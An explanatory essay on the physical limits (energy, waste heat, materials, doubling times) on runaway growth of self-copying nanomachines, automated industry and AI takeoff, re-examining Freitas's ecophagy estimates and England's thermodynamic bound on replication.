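# Physical limits on runaway growth: what energy, heat, materials and doubling times rule out

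## Runaway growth and the two kinds of physical limit

Runaway growth is growth that feeds on its own output. A bacterium in warm broth divides, both halves divide again, and the colony grows faster the larger it gets, until the nutrients run out. Most runaway processes end early and do little harm. People who study catastrophic risk worry about a few possible exceptions: microscopic machines that eat living matter, an automated economy that copies its own factories, and AI that speeds up AI research. These technologies have little in common, but each needs energy, gives off heat, uses up material and takes time to complete each cycle, which limits how fast it can grow and how large it can get.

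Ecophagy, popularly called grey goo, is the consumption of the biosphere by self-copying machines. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to popularise molecular nanotechnology, raised the danger in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, where he imagined artificial "bacteria" that blow about like pollen and turn the living world to dust within days. The term "ecophagy" comes from Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, an early attempt to quantify the idea. Living matter would supply such machines with both carbon and fuel, whereas ordinary rock holds very little usable energy. Nobody has built such a machine, and Freitas thought one was highly unlikely to arise by accident.

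The industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production once robots and AI can build more robots, factories and chips without human labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) sketches a sequence in which AI first directs human workers, then robot factories replace them, and finally atomic-scale machines arrive. A whole economy can be a replicator (anything that makes working copies of itself) if its factories together make every part of every machine they use, even if no single robot can copy itself. Labour prevents this today, since a second factory is little use without people to staff it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that output could double about once a year if labour were no longer the constraint.

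AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI already does part of this work by writing code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said he thought this loop probably would not run away, though he did not dismiss the possibility. Unlike mass or the number of factories, ability has no agreed unit, so physical limits apply to AI indirectly, through its chips, its electricity and the time each round of improvement takes.

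### Growth rates and doubling times

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's example of growth by copying, in which a replicator takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to copy itself. If only the original makes copies, it makes 36 in ten hours. If every copy also makes copies, there are more than 68 billion replicators after the same ten hours.

The 36 are linear growth, in which each period adds the same amount. The 68 billion are exponential growth, in which each period adds the same proportion. That proportion is the growth rate, and the time the quantity takes to double is the doubling time, which stays constant as long as the growth rate does. Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, gives the rule of thumb: divide 70 by the percentage growth per year. At 5% a year a quantity doubles in 14 years and quadruples in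 28. The exact version, for a quantity that starts at N₀ and grows continuously at rate r, is

N(t) = N₀ e^(rt) = N₀ 2^(t/T), with T = 0.693 / r,

where T is the doubling time and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. (At high rates it matters how one counts. Doubling every year is 100% growth from one year's end to the next, but a continuous rate of 69%.)

Growth is faster than exponential when the growth rate keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Forethought expects this of robots, because things get cheaper to make as factories gain experience, and guesses that the stock of robots would have to double between one and five times for its growth rate to double. If one doubling is enough and the first takes a year, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and the whole infinite series adds up to two years, at which point there would be infinitely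 many robots. Growth would have to slow before then. Some accelerating growth doesn't reach infinity at a fixed date. Ord notes that a quantity growing 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date.

Growth can also be slower than exponential even when every unit can copy itself. If the machines in the middle of a patch have used up the material around them, only those at the edge can keep copying, and Freitas observes that the patch then grows only as a power of time. If the edge advances at a steady speed and the patch covers one hectare on the first day, it will cover 100 hectares by the tenth. A patch that started at the same size and doubled daily would cover 512.

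### One replicator to the whole biosphere

Freitas puts the smallest plausible ecophagic machine at about 70 million atoms, or 1.7×10⁻¹⁸ kg. The carbon in all living things would make about 1.2×10¹⁵ kg of such machines. That is 7×10³² times the mass of one machine, so a single machine would need about 109 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of that ratio) to reach it.

For most of those doublings there is next to nothing to see. After 54 of them, half the journey by count, all the machines in the world together weigh about 30 grams. They reach a tonne at the 69th doubling. At the 99th they amount to roughly a thousandth of the final mass, so the last ten doublings supply 99.9% of it and the very last one supplies half. (The same arithmetic applies to a resource that something eats at an exponentially growing rate. *Albert Bartlett and Implications of Exponential Growth*, a conference abstract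 on Bartlett's teaching, notes that each doubling period uses up about as much as all earlier history, or more.)

With a copying time of 100 seconds, 109 doublings take about three hours, and the last ten take 17 minutes. Freitas gives a shorter total, 7,600 seconds, because he assumes that each finished part of a half-built machine starts working at once. The mass then grows by a factor of 2.718 in every copying time instead of 2, so 76 copying times are enough. Both figures leave out waste heat, which would greatly lengthen the final doublings.

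### Speed limits and size limits

A speed limit, such as a shortest possible doubling time, restricts how fast something can grow. A size limit, such as the most power a planet can shed as heat, restricts how large it can become. Ord makes the same distinction for AI, where a ceiling on ability makes growth level off, while a cap on the growth rate slows faster-than-exponential growth to ordinary exponential growth without stopping it.

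A size limit, which is easy to mistake for a speed limit, does not restrict how fast growth approaches it. A ceiling 100 times today's level is only 6.6 doublings away, since seven doublings multiply a quantity by 128. How long that takes depends on the doubling time, and real and imagined doubling times vary widely. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) reports that world energy use grew about 2.1% a year from 1964 to 2024, and puts the recent growth of data-centre power at 15% a year. The world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to a finding by the research group Epoch AI that 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists among its sources.

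| What grows | Doubling time | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Anything at 1% a year | 69 years | 460 years |
| World energy use, 1964–2024 rate | 32 years | 215 years |
| Data-centre power, recent rate | 4.6 years | 31 years |
| Automated economy, Binder's estimate | 1 year | 6.6 years |
| AI computing capacity, present rate | 7 months | 3.9 years |
| Drexler's imagined replicator | 1,000 seconds | 1.8 hours |

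The time to reach a size limit is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to today's level, divided by the growth rate. Nachtrieb and Smith apply this formula to the energy use at which waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, about 22,000 times today's. Reaching that level would take 1,000 years at 1% annual growth and 67 years at 15%. The arithmetic is correct, but the 67-year figure calls for caution because it assumes that all energy use grows as fast as AI's, and AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

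Growth takes only a little longer to reach a higher size limit, because the time needed increases with the logarithm of the limit. In a classroom example from NSTA, the American science teachers' association, bacteria that double every minute start as a single cell at 11:00 and fill their bottle at noon. With three more bottles, they fill all four by 12:02. An error in the size limit therefore has little effect on the estimated date, but the wait is proportional to the doubling time, so a doubling time twice as long makes the wait twice as long.

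Robot growth is subject to both limits. Forethought estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run about 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, if each drew 100 watts as a human body does. Fewer than 100,000 existed at the time, so the number could grow by a factor of a billion, or 30 doublings, before reaching that ceiling. If no doubling can take less than a week, robots on the quick learning curve described earlier, with a first doubling of one year, hit this speed limit after six doublings. They then double weekly and reach 10¹⁴ about 2.4 years after the start. On the slow curve, where the growth rate doubles only after every five doublings, they take almost ten years to reach the same ceiling.

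### The physics behind the limits

Most of the limits on runaway growth follow from a few facts about energy. Energy is conserved, so a replicator can use only what it takes in or already holds. The energy it uses ends up as heat, except what stays in the product. Friction turns a motor's work into heat, and a chip turns practically all its electricity into heat. If a process uses 100 megajoules (MJ) to turn carbon dioxide into a kilogram of diamond, about 33 MJ remain in the diamond as chemical energy. The other 67 MJ, the heat per kilogram, warm the surroundings.

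The heat then has to go somewhere. For a planet in empty space there is only one exit, infrared radiation, as the physicist Tom Murphy explains in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, a dialogue on the website Resilience. The power a warm body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, which means temperature in kelvins, counted from absolute zero. In symbols, a surface of area A radiates

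P = εσAT⁴,

where T is now the temperature, σ is a constant of nature (5.67×10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth) and ε, the emissivity, is 1 for a perfect radiator and less for anything real. A perfectly radiating square metre gives off 390 watts at 15 °C and about 1,100 watts at 100 °C. A hot surface therefore sheds far more heat than a mild one. It also follows that no heat limit means anything until someone names the highest temperature they will allow.

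Finally, making a material takes a minimum amount of energy. Freitas gives 33 MJ per kilogram for diamond made from carbon dioxide, which is also the energy a kilogram of diamond releases when it burns back to carbon dioxide. If making it took only 20 MJ, each cycle of making and burning a kilogram would create 13 MJ from nothing, violating conservation of energy. The minimum depends on the starting material, however. By Freitas's figures, glucose holds 16 MJ per kilogram and is 40% carbon, so it holds 40 MJ per kilogram of carbon. That is more than the diamond needs, so the 33 MJ minimum does not apply to a machine that makes diamond from sugar.

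### Valid bounds and useful ones

A bound is valid if no physically possible process can beat it. The diamond minimum passes this test for carbon dioxide, because beating it would require creating energy from nothing. Many figures called bounds fail the test. Forethought gives days or weeks as an "upper bound" on how fast robots could double, because fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can double in days, but they don't show that nothing can double faster, and bacteria do.

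To be useful, a valid bound must also be tight, meaning that the real process could come close to it. A bound is loose if something else stops the process long before. According to University of Texas' *Exponential Population Growth*, bacteria that divide every 20 minutes would cover the Earth a foot deep within 36 hours, which is 108 doublings, nearly the same count as for Freitas's machines. Bacteria have been able to divide this fast for a very long time but have never covered the Earth, because food runs out. Their fastest division time is a valid speed limit, but it has almost no bearing on how many bacteria there are. Economies may have even looser bounds. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that tasks not yet automated act as weak links and delay the large gains from AI. If he is right, growth could stay slow for years without coming anywhere near a limit set by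 heat or materials. Since a process has to respect every valid bound at once, the most useful bound to find is the strictest.

The usefulness of a bound can also depend on the growth rate. Murphy assumes that energy use keeps growing at its historical rate, which UC San Diego reports as tenfold per century, or about 2.3% a year. At that rate, waste heat would boil the Earth in roughly 400 years. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, called this correct but beside the point, saying Murphy might as well have mentioned that the Sun will eventually explode. Smith's objection is fair for an economy growing at 2.3%, because almost anything else could intervene within four centuries. But energy use would grow by a factor of 10,000 in those 400 years, which is only about 13 doublings, so an economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach the same point in about 13 years.

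## How fast a machine or an organism can copy itself

The doubling time of anything that grows by copying itself depends mainly on its copying time, which is how long one unit takes to make another. Biologists can measure this for a bacterium by timing its growth in a flask. Nobody has built a molecular machine that copies itself, so the usual figures for such machines come from counting the atoms in a hypothetical design and dividing by the number its arm is assumed to place per second.

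### Seventy million atoms at a million a second

Drexler calculated that a molecular factory, which builds its products up from molecules in several stages, could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. Freitas reasoned that a machine designed only to copy itself could be simpler and quicker than such a factory, which could make many other things. He started from a robot arm that Drexler had designed on paper, which has 4 million atoms, not counting its base, power supply and controls. Its tip would move at 1 centimetre per second along arcs of 10 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), making a million movements a second. Freitas guessed that his smallest replicator, with two such arms and a small computer, would need 70 million atoms. It would weigh about as much as the smallest cells that can live on their own.

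If each movement places one atom, one arm needs 70 seconds for the whole job and two arms need 35. Freitas rounds up to about 100 seconds. That leaves little margin, because the calculation assumes that every movement puts the right atom in the right place and that the arms never wait for parts or power. A machine feeding on leaves and soil would first have to take other molecules apart, and it might wait a long time for the scarcer elements it needs.

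Freitas considers moving the arm tips at up to 100 centimetres per second, which might cut the copying time to 1 second, but thinks this is probably unachievable. Fast-moving parts lose energy to drag from the vibrations of the atoms around them. If the drag rises in proportion to speed, an arm moving 100 times as fast uses 100 times as much energy for each movement. It also makes 100 times as many movements a second, so it gives off 10,000 times as much heat.

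Hot machines also make more mistakes. Freitas gives the example of a 10-nanometre sensor measuring a tiny force. Its reading is wrong 0.2% of the time at 300 kelvins (roughly room temperature), 3% at 500 kelvins and 16% at 1,000 kelvins. If each of the 70 million placements relied on one such reading, there would be 140,000 errors per copy at room temperature and 11 million at 1,000 kelvins. So even a cool machine would need some way to catch its errors, which would take time.

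The 100 seconds is an optimistic engineering estimate. It is not a physical limit like the minimum energy for making diamond from carbon dioxide, which follows from conservation of energy. Freitas and Merkle found that their own design for a molecular assembler would copy itself at least 1,000 times more slowly than living things of the same mass.

### Bacteria, duckweed and flies

Freitas compared his machine with the fastest bacteria he knew of, which divide every 15 to 20 minutes. The record is now 9.8 minutes, held by *Vibrio natriegens*, a harmless marine bacterium. *Chasing bacterial chassis for metabolic engineering* gives that figure only for a rich broth with added sea salt. In the same broth with a different mix of salts, the bacterium takes 15 minutes to divide. As *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality* notes, biologists have seen the very fast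 rates mainly for short periods and in rich media, which supply most of a bacterium's building blocks ready-made.

Organisms that build themselves from carbon dioxide, water and sunlight are slower. The fastest single-celled algae take a few hours to double. Duckweeds, tiny plants that float on ponds, are among the fastest-growing plants known, but their doubling times vary widely with species and conditions. *Comparative Transcriptomic and Physiological Profiling Reveals Species-Associated Differences Across Five Duckweed Species* (2026) gives 24 to 48 hours under optimal conditions. In *Growth Variation Among Thai Duckweed Species Under Axenic Conditions* (2026), the frond area of four species from Thailand took 4.6 to 28 days to double.

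An animal population's doubling time can be much shorter than its copying time because one female can produce many offspring. A fruit fly at 29 °C takes seven days to develop from egg to adult, but a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Forethought calculates that one pair could become 202 adults in eight days if every egg survives. That is 6.7 doublings, or one every 29 hours. A population of machines that each make one copy at a time can double no faster than a machine copies itself.

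### Why larger replicators are slower

The times above run roughly in order of size. Freitas and Merkle plotted copying time against mass for 126 species and nine real or proposed machines, and drew the trend line

t = 1.78×10⁷ × M^(1/4),

with t in seconds and M in kilograms. A replicator 10,000 times heavier than another therefore takes about ten times as long.

For organisms, the exponent follows from how fast they can take in energy. An animal's energy intake rises with roughly the ¾ power of its mass, M, so an elephant eats far more than a mouse but less per kilogram. The energy needed to build a copy is proportional to M, so the time needed to gather it scales roughly as M/M^(3/4), or M^(1/4). One explanation for the ¾ power, which Freitas and Merkle cite, is that large bodies have to deliver everything through branching networks such as blood vessels.

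Machines have no such networks, so a simpler argument applies. Suppose two robot arms have the same design, but one is ten times as long. If both tips move at the same speed, the longer arm takes ten times as long over each movement, and it needs the same number of movements to build its copy. Copying time is then proportional to length, and so to the cube root of mass, which is a stronger dependence on size than in animals.

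The trend-line times in the table come from putting each mass into the formula, using about 1 milligram for the fly and about 300 grams for the rat.

| Replicator | Mass | Trend-line time | Actual or proposed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's molecular machine (imagined) | 1.7×10⁻¹⁸ kg | 11 minutes | 100 seconds |
| Fast-growing bacterium | 10⁻¹⁵ kg | 53 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
| Fruit fly | 10⁻⁶ kg | 6.5 days | 7 days, egg to adult |
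| Rat | 0.3 kg | 5 months | 6 weeks (population doubling) |
| Lackner and Wendt's "auxon" (proposed) | 20 kg | 14 months | 4.6 months |
| NASA's lunar factory (proposed) | 100 tonnes | 10 years | 1 year |
| Self-copying space probe (proposed) | 443 tonnes | 15 years | 54 years |

The line is a loose guide. Freitas and Merkle describe the three large machines as lying close to it, which here means within a factor of ten. They conclude that self-copying machines a metre or more across, built without nanotechnology, would probably need months or years per copy. At a month to a year per copy, growing a millionfold, which takes 20 doublings, would take about 2 to 20 years. At 1,000 seconds per copy the same growth takes five and a half hours. (Freitas and Merkle print 200,000 seconds, or about two and a half days, which is ten times too long for 20 copying times.)

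A small Lego robot on the chart copies itself far faster than its mass would suggest. The comparison overstates its ability to copy itself, because someone else has already made the bricks. How much a replicator must make for itself can affect its copying time as much as its size does.

### England's bound on heat

A trend can have exceptions. The physicist Jeremy England looked for a stricter limit, the minimum heat that the second law of thermodynamics requires any replicator to give off. *Statistical physics of self-replication* (England, 2013) starts with single movements of atoms, any of which can in principle run backwards. If a movement gives off heat Q to surroundings at temperature T, it is more likely to run forwards than backwards by a factor of e^(Q/kT). Here k is Boltzmann's constant, and kT, the natural unit of energy for molecules, is about 4.3×10⁻²¹ joules in a warm flask.

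England then sorts all the possible arrangements of atoms in the flask into groups. Group I contains every arrangement with one bacterium and its food, and group II every arrangement with two bacteria. Averaging over all the routes from I to II gives

Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln [ P(I→II) / P(II→I) ],

where Q is now the average heat released and ΔS is the change in the entropy, or disorder, of the flask's contents, in units of k. P(I→II) is the chance that one bacterium becomes two in a given time, and P(II→I) is the chance that two become one again, with the other turning back into food. The less likely the reversal, the more entropy the copying must produce. For a simple replicator that copies itself at rate g and falls back into its raw materials at rate δ, the right-hand side is ln(g/δ).

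England applies this limit to an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour by joining two pieces with a single bond. The bond lasts about four years in water, so the reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and it releases about 10. The minimum is higher for bonds that last longer. The same bond in DNA lasts some 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16 kilocalories, more than the reaction can supply. On this reasoning, DNA could not copy itself in the same way at the same speed.

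For *E. coli*, the common gut bacterium, England assumed that a cell was less likely to turn back into broth than all 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links in its proteins, were to break by themselves. One such bond lasts about 600 years. The minimum heat came to 42 kT per bond. A real cell dividing every 20 minutes gives off 220 kT per bond, which is less than six times the minimum. Per kilogram of dry cell, that is about 5 MJ of heat against a minimum of about 1 MJ. The factor of six is uncertain, however. A 2012 draft of the paper put it at less than three, and the minimum nearly halved when he changed his model of how a cell might fall apart.

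Bacteria do not grow close to a physical speed limit, despite the factor of six, because the minimum heat depends on growth speed only through a logarithm. Solving England's equations for a cell that divides every two minutes instead of every twenty gives a minimum heat only about 12% higher. England writes that the second law might allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster for the same heat, but that the slowest chemical reactions in the cell limit its growth much sooner.

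Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, goes further and denies that the formula links heat to growth and decay at all. In the simplest chemical replicator, the exact reverse of copying requires two copies to meet, so that one can turn the other back into raw material. This happens at a rate proportional to the square of their number, but England's model needs a fixed rate, δ, for each copy. If single copies did fall back into raw materials at a fixed rate, the laws of thermodynamics would require the raw materials to assemble by themselves at least as fast as existing copies made new ones, and the thing would not really be a replicator.

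Bacteria do not turn back into sugar and oxygen when they die. Kolchinsky puts the actual death rate of *E. coli*, about one in 2,000 per generation, into England's formula and gets a minimum of 7.6 kT for the whole cell. That is less than the energy from splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, and over 40 billion times less than the entropy the cell actually produces. For RNA, England uses a shortcut, assuming that exact reversal is slower than ordinary breakdown in water, but this can also fail. With enough of the right by-product in solution, reversal can take a minute per link instead of years.

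The general inequality still holds. Ruelle (2015) rederived it from different assumptions in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, and Kolchinsky accepts it. But Kolchinsky disputes applying it to replicators with constant growth and death rates, the case that matters for runaway growth. On either view, the second law barely constrains how long copying takes.

### From fruit flies to factories

Living things are evidence of how fast physics allows copying, even if physics sets no minimum time. Forethought's estimate that robots might eventually double in days or weeks is based on flies and rats. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes a similar argument from fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and limbs and can double their mass in under a week. The paper argues that if people could build useful robots that copied themselves as fast,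 industry as a whole might double as fast too. It also cites two faster but simpler cases, duckweed, which can double in under 48 hours, and *Vibrio natriegens*, which can double in under ten minutes. It notes that industry, unlike flies, needs planning permission, and it does not claim that industry will double as fast as flies do.

The comparison with biology has some merit. A fly is a machine with sensors, muscles and a control system, and it assembles itself in a week from rotting fruit. MacAskill and Moorhouse also give two reasons why industry might do better than biology. Predators, disease and food shortages hold back wild populations but would hardly affect a factory. Engineers can spend years on equipment that becomes useful only later, which natural selection cannot do.

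The weak step is assuming that an industrial economy could copy itself as fast as a fly does. A fly is made of soft materials and eats food that contains most of the parts it needs, while an industrial economy has to copy furnaces, turbines, power lines and chip plants, starting from rock. No organism smelts steel or makes a computer chip. Forethought suggests that fast replicators might multiply first and then, on some signal, stop copying themselves and start building more complex machines. It also concedes that a fly cannot follow arbitrary instructions, because there is no code for writing them. Even with such replicators, the economy could not keep doubling weekly if every doubling also needed new chip plants that took a year to build.

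Duckweed partly answers the complaint about ready-made food, because it builds itself from air, water, dissolved salts and light. In the online discussion of Forethought's essay, someone used it in this way and said that such plants replicate in hours or days. A reader corrected the figure with the measurements of Ziegler, Adelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Relative in vitro growth rates of duckweeds (Lemnaceae)*, who tested 39 strains of 13 species. The doubling times ran from 1.34 to 4.54 days. The correction rules out "hours" for typical duckweed, but it leaves MacAskill and Moorhouse's 48 hours standing for the fastest strains. Duckweed still gets its atoms in an easy form, already dispersed in air and water, and never has to crush or melt anything. (Another reader raised the separate point that a solar-powered factory has to wait for its energy.)

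Size is perhaps the more serious problem. Flies can double in a week, but each weighs only a milligram. The trend line that fits them implies that a 100-tonne factory would take ten years to double, which is slower than economists' estimates for an automated economy. A forecast that uses biology as a guide to industrial growth therefore needs to state how large the replicators are. Forethought expects machines to shrink, partly because smaller things have more surface for their mass and can take in material faster, and its last stage of industrial growth consists of atomic-scale machinery. Doubling times of days are much easier to believe for that stage than for factories full of humanoid robots, but the forecast then depends on a technology that nobody has, and flies provide little evidence that anyone can build it.

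### Spreading from a moving edge

A replicator also has to reach its food. If only the edge of a patch can still grow, and the edge advances at a steady speed, the patch's area doubles in about 0.41 times its current age. A one-day-old patch takes about ten hours to double, and a ten-day-old patch takes about four days.

Exponential growth gives way to this slower kind when the patch's edge can't move outwards fast enough. For the area of a round patch of radius r to keep doubling in a time T, its edge must advance at 0.35 r/T, so the required speed rises as the patch grows. Freitas takes 10 metres per second as the top speed for drifting replicators, because it is about the average wind speed and also near the limit for tiny machines that fly under their own power. At that speed, a patch that doubles every 100 seconds can grow exponentially only until its radius reaches about 3 kilometres,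 while one that doubles daily could do so until its radius reaches about 2,500 kilometres.

To cover the whole Earth, the replicators have to travel. Freitas estimates the minimum time as

t ≥ (1/v) × √(4πR²/N),

where v is the speed at which they spread, R the radius of the Earth and N the number of evenly spaced places where someone releases them. A single site at 10 metres per second gives 26 days, which he rounds up to 30. For machines with a copying time of 100 seconds, this replaces a conversion time of a few hours with one of several weeks. For machines that copy themselves once a day it hardly matters, since their 109 doublings would take more than three months anyway.

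The limit is weak because the time falls with the square root of the number of release sites. A hundred sites cut it to about three days, and 10,000 to about six hours. Freitas imagines aircraft scattering replicators, and notes that machines able to clump together into larger flyers might travel at 100 to 1,000 metres per second. He concludes that travel alone does not rule out destroying the biosphere in 1,000 seconds or less. For replicators moving at wind speed, spreading that quickly would take about five million release sites, one every ten kilometres over land and sea. An attacker might arrange some of these, but an accident would most likely begin in one place.

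## Waste heat as a limit on ecophagy

If ecophagic machines were released in enough places, copying time and travel alone would not stop them from consuming the biosphere within hours. Freitas thought that waste heat would slow them far more, because machines that multiplied faster than the Earth could radiate their heat away would overheat the biomass they fed on. He concluded that machines wasting 100 MJ per kilogram would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they warmed the planet by no more than 4°C, or about seven months if the average temperature rose to 300 K (27°C).

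The principle is sound, but both times are too long even with Freitas's own inputs. Both times also depend on the heat released per kilogram, which nobody knows to within a factor of 1,000.

### How much heat a kilogram costs

Drexler estimated that machines doing carbon chemistry by straightforward methods, with no special effort to save energy, would give off about 100 MJ of heat for each kilogram they made. He thought 0.1 MJ might be possible in theory if nearly every step were reversible, so that the machine recovered almost all the energy it used. Ralph Merkle conjectured that the heat could be close to zero in special cases. Freitas calculates how long ecophagy would take at 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 MJ per kilogram, but bases his conclusions on 100. He argues that early machines would waste energy, and that digesting every kind of living matter would take especially complicated chemistry.

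For comparison, he gives 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon for plants, which suggests that nature already gives off much less heat than 100 MJ per kilogram. He gets this by dividing the power that goes into plant growth worldwide by the carbon that plants fix each second. But the result seems to be the energy that plants store, not the heat they give off. Glucose holds 40 MJ per kilogram of carbon, and Schramski, Gattie and Brown (2015), in *Human domination of the biosphere*, use 35 MJ for living matter in general.

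England's figures imply 5 MJ per kilogram for fast-growing *E. coli*, which is a better comparison, although it is easier for a bacterium to grow in rich broth than for a machine to build diamond from leaves.

The bottom of the range would be hard to reach for a machine that feeds on sugar. Carbon from glucose has 7 MJ per kilogram more chemical energy than diamond, and this surplus becomes heat unless the machine stores it in a by-product such as hydrogen. To give off only 0.1 MJ per kilogram, the machine would have to store nearly all of the surplus.

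### The radiation balance

Freitas treats the Earth as a bare ball in sunlight. It receives 1.75×10¹⁷ watts from the Sun and, with an emissivity of 0.97, radiates 2.8×10⁷ T⁴ watts over its whole surface. With no machines, the two are equal at 281 K, or 8°C. A warmer Earth radiates more than it gets from the Sun, and the difference is the heat that machines can give off without warming it further:

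P = 2.8×10⁷ T⁴ − 1.75×10¹⁷ watts.

At 285 K, four degrees warmer, this spare heat is 1.0×10¹⁶ watts, about 600 times the 16.8 trillion watts humanity used in 2013. At 300 K it is 5.2×10¹⁶ watts.

Freitas then looks at the last doubling, in which the machines grow from half their final mass to all of it. If this doubling releases E joules, it must take at least

t = E / P.

The table gives his times for several temperatures, along with the spare heat that follows from his formula.

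| Highest average temperature | Spare heat | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 100 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 1.0×10¹⁶ W | 5×10⁴ s (14 hours) | 5×10⁶ s (2 months) | 5×10⁷ s (19 months) |
| 300 K (27°C) | 5.2×10¹⁶ W | 10⁴ s (3 hours) | 10⁶ s (12 days) | 10⁷ s (4 months) |
| 320 K (47°C) | 1.2×10¹⁷ W | 4×10³ s (1 hour) | 4×10⁵ s (5 days) | 4×10⁶ s (7 weeks) |
| 373 K (100°C) | 3.7×10¹⁷ W | 10³ s (17 minutes) | 10⁵ s (28 hours) | 10⁶ s (12 days) |
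| 500 K (227°C) | 1.6×10¹⁸ W | 300 s (5 minutes) | 3×10⁴ s (8 hours) | 3×10⁵ s (3.5 days) |

Which row applies depends on how much heat the machines can tolerate and whether they are meant to stay hidden. Sapphire parts would soften only at about 2,070 K, and diamond burns in air at 870 to 1,070 K. The biomass that the machines consume would break down at much lower temperatures. Wood can catch fire at about 500 K, glucose caramelises at 433 K, and water boils at 373 K, which would end any chemistry that relies on solutions at normal pressure. The boiling point of water is therefore a reasonable ceiling for machines that don't need to stay hidden. At that limit, they could work almost 40 times as fast as in the 4°C case.

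### When heat takes over

At first heat hardly matters, because a small population gives off very little. Suppose a mass M of machines makes M/τ kilograms of new machine per second, where τ is the copying time, and gives off h joules per kilogram. Its heat output is then hM/τ watts. Exponential growth has to stop when this equals the spare heat P, at a mass of

M = Pτ / h.

For a copying time of 100 seconds, an energy use of 100 MJ per kilogram and a temperature ceiling of 300 K, Freitas puts the limit on the machines' total mass at about 5×10¹⁰ kg, or 0.001% of the mass of all living things. A single machine could multiply to that mass in less than two hours.

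From then on, the whole population can make only about 5×10⁸ kg of new machines per second, however large it becomes. Growth is now linear, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Machines that copied themselves in one second would reach the limit sooner, at a total mass of 5×10⁸ kg instead of 5×10¹⁰ kg, but would then make the same 5×10⁸ kg per second.

Machines that copy themselves slowly might never reach the heat limit. Even at Freitas's full final mass of 1.2×10¹⁵ kg, machines with a copying time of more than about 27 days would stay within the spare heat at 300 K.

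### Seven months or one

At 5.2×10⁸ kg per second, making 1.2×10¹⁵ kg of machines takes 2.3 million seconds, which is also about 27 days. Freitas gives seven months for the same case. Two steps in his calculation explain the difference.

Freitas's times for the last doubling at 100 MJ per kilogram all imply about 5×10²³ joules of heat. Dividing that by 100 MJ per kilogram gives 5×10¹⁵ kg, his estimate of the mass of all living matter. But Drexler's 100 MJ applies to a kilogram of finished product, and Freitas expects only the carbon, 23% of living matter, to end up in the machines. Counting heat for all the living matter therefore overstates each time by a factor of more than four.

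He then multiplies the length of the last doubling by two to get the whole heat-limited period, because each earlier doubling takes half as long as the one after it, so all the earlier doublings together take as long as the last. That would be correct if the 5×10²³ joules covered only the half of the product made in the last doubling. They already cover more than the whole product, so the extra factor of two counts the heat twice. The two steps together lengthen the time about eightfold.

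The same flaw also affects Freitas's claim that about 17 doublings remain when the replicators reach 5×10¹⁰ kg and waste heat becomes the limit. They would need 17 doublings to match the mass of all living things, but only 14 or 15 to use up those organisms' carbon.

The 20 months in the 4°C case is the length of the last doubling and leaves out the factor of two, so it isn't comparable with the seven months. If the machines use energy only for what they build, the 4°C case takes about four and a half months.

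### The energy in living things

Living things don't hold enough energy to produce 5×10²³ joules of heat, which counts against the larger energy figure even if machines have to take apart everything they eat, including the parts they throw away. Freitas estimates that burning the whole biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, and even that is too high, because he applies the energy content of dry wood to a mass that is mostly water.

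Schramski and colleagues estimate that all living matter contains 1.9×10²² joules of energy, based on 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, reached the same carbon total by adding estimates for each kingdom of life, and judged it uncertain by a factor of 1.7. Their total is half of Freitas's figure. About 15% of living matter is deep underground, mostly as microbes with slow metabolisms, where machines feeding at the surface would not reach it.

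Halving the carbon cuts the 27 days to about 12, but the shortage of energy has a larger effect. Building a kilogram of diamond machine takes 133 MJ, of which 100 MJ is released as heat and 33 MJ stays in the machine. Living matter supplies 35 MJ per kilogram of carbon, so for every kilogram of carbon built into a machine, the machines would have to burn almost three more. The air holds plenty of oxygen for this. The living matter would run out with about a quarter of its carbon in machines and three quarters in the air as carbon dioxide. Freitas allows for something like this when he says that conversion might not finish on chemical energy alone, and that carbon released as carbon dioxide would still be lost to the biosphere.

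Eating everything in this way would release about 1.4×10²² joules as heat, which the Earth could shed in three days at 300 K.

| Heat counted, at 100 MJ/kg and 300 K | Total heat | Time to radiate it |
|---|---|---|
| All living matter, counted twice (Freitas's seven months) | 10²⁴ J | 7 months |
| All living matter, counted once | 5×10²³ J | 3.7 months |
| Only the carbon that becomes machines | 1.2×10²³ J | 27 days |
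| The same, with 550 billion tonnes of carbon | 5.5×10²² J | 12 days |
| Only what the energy in living matter can supply | 1.4×10²² J | 3 days |

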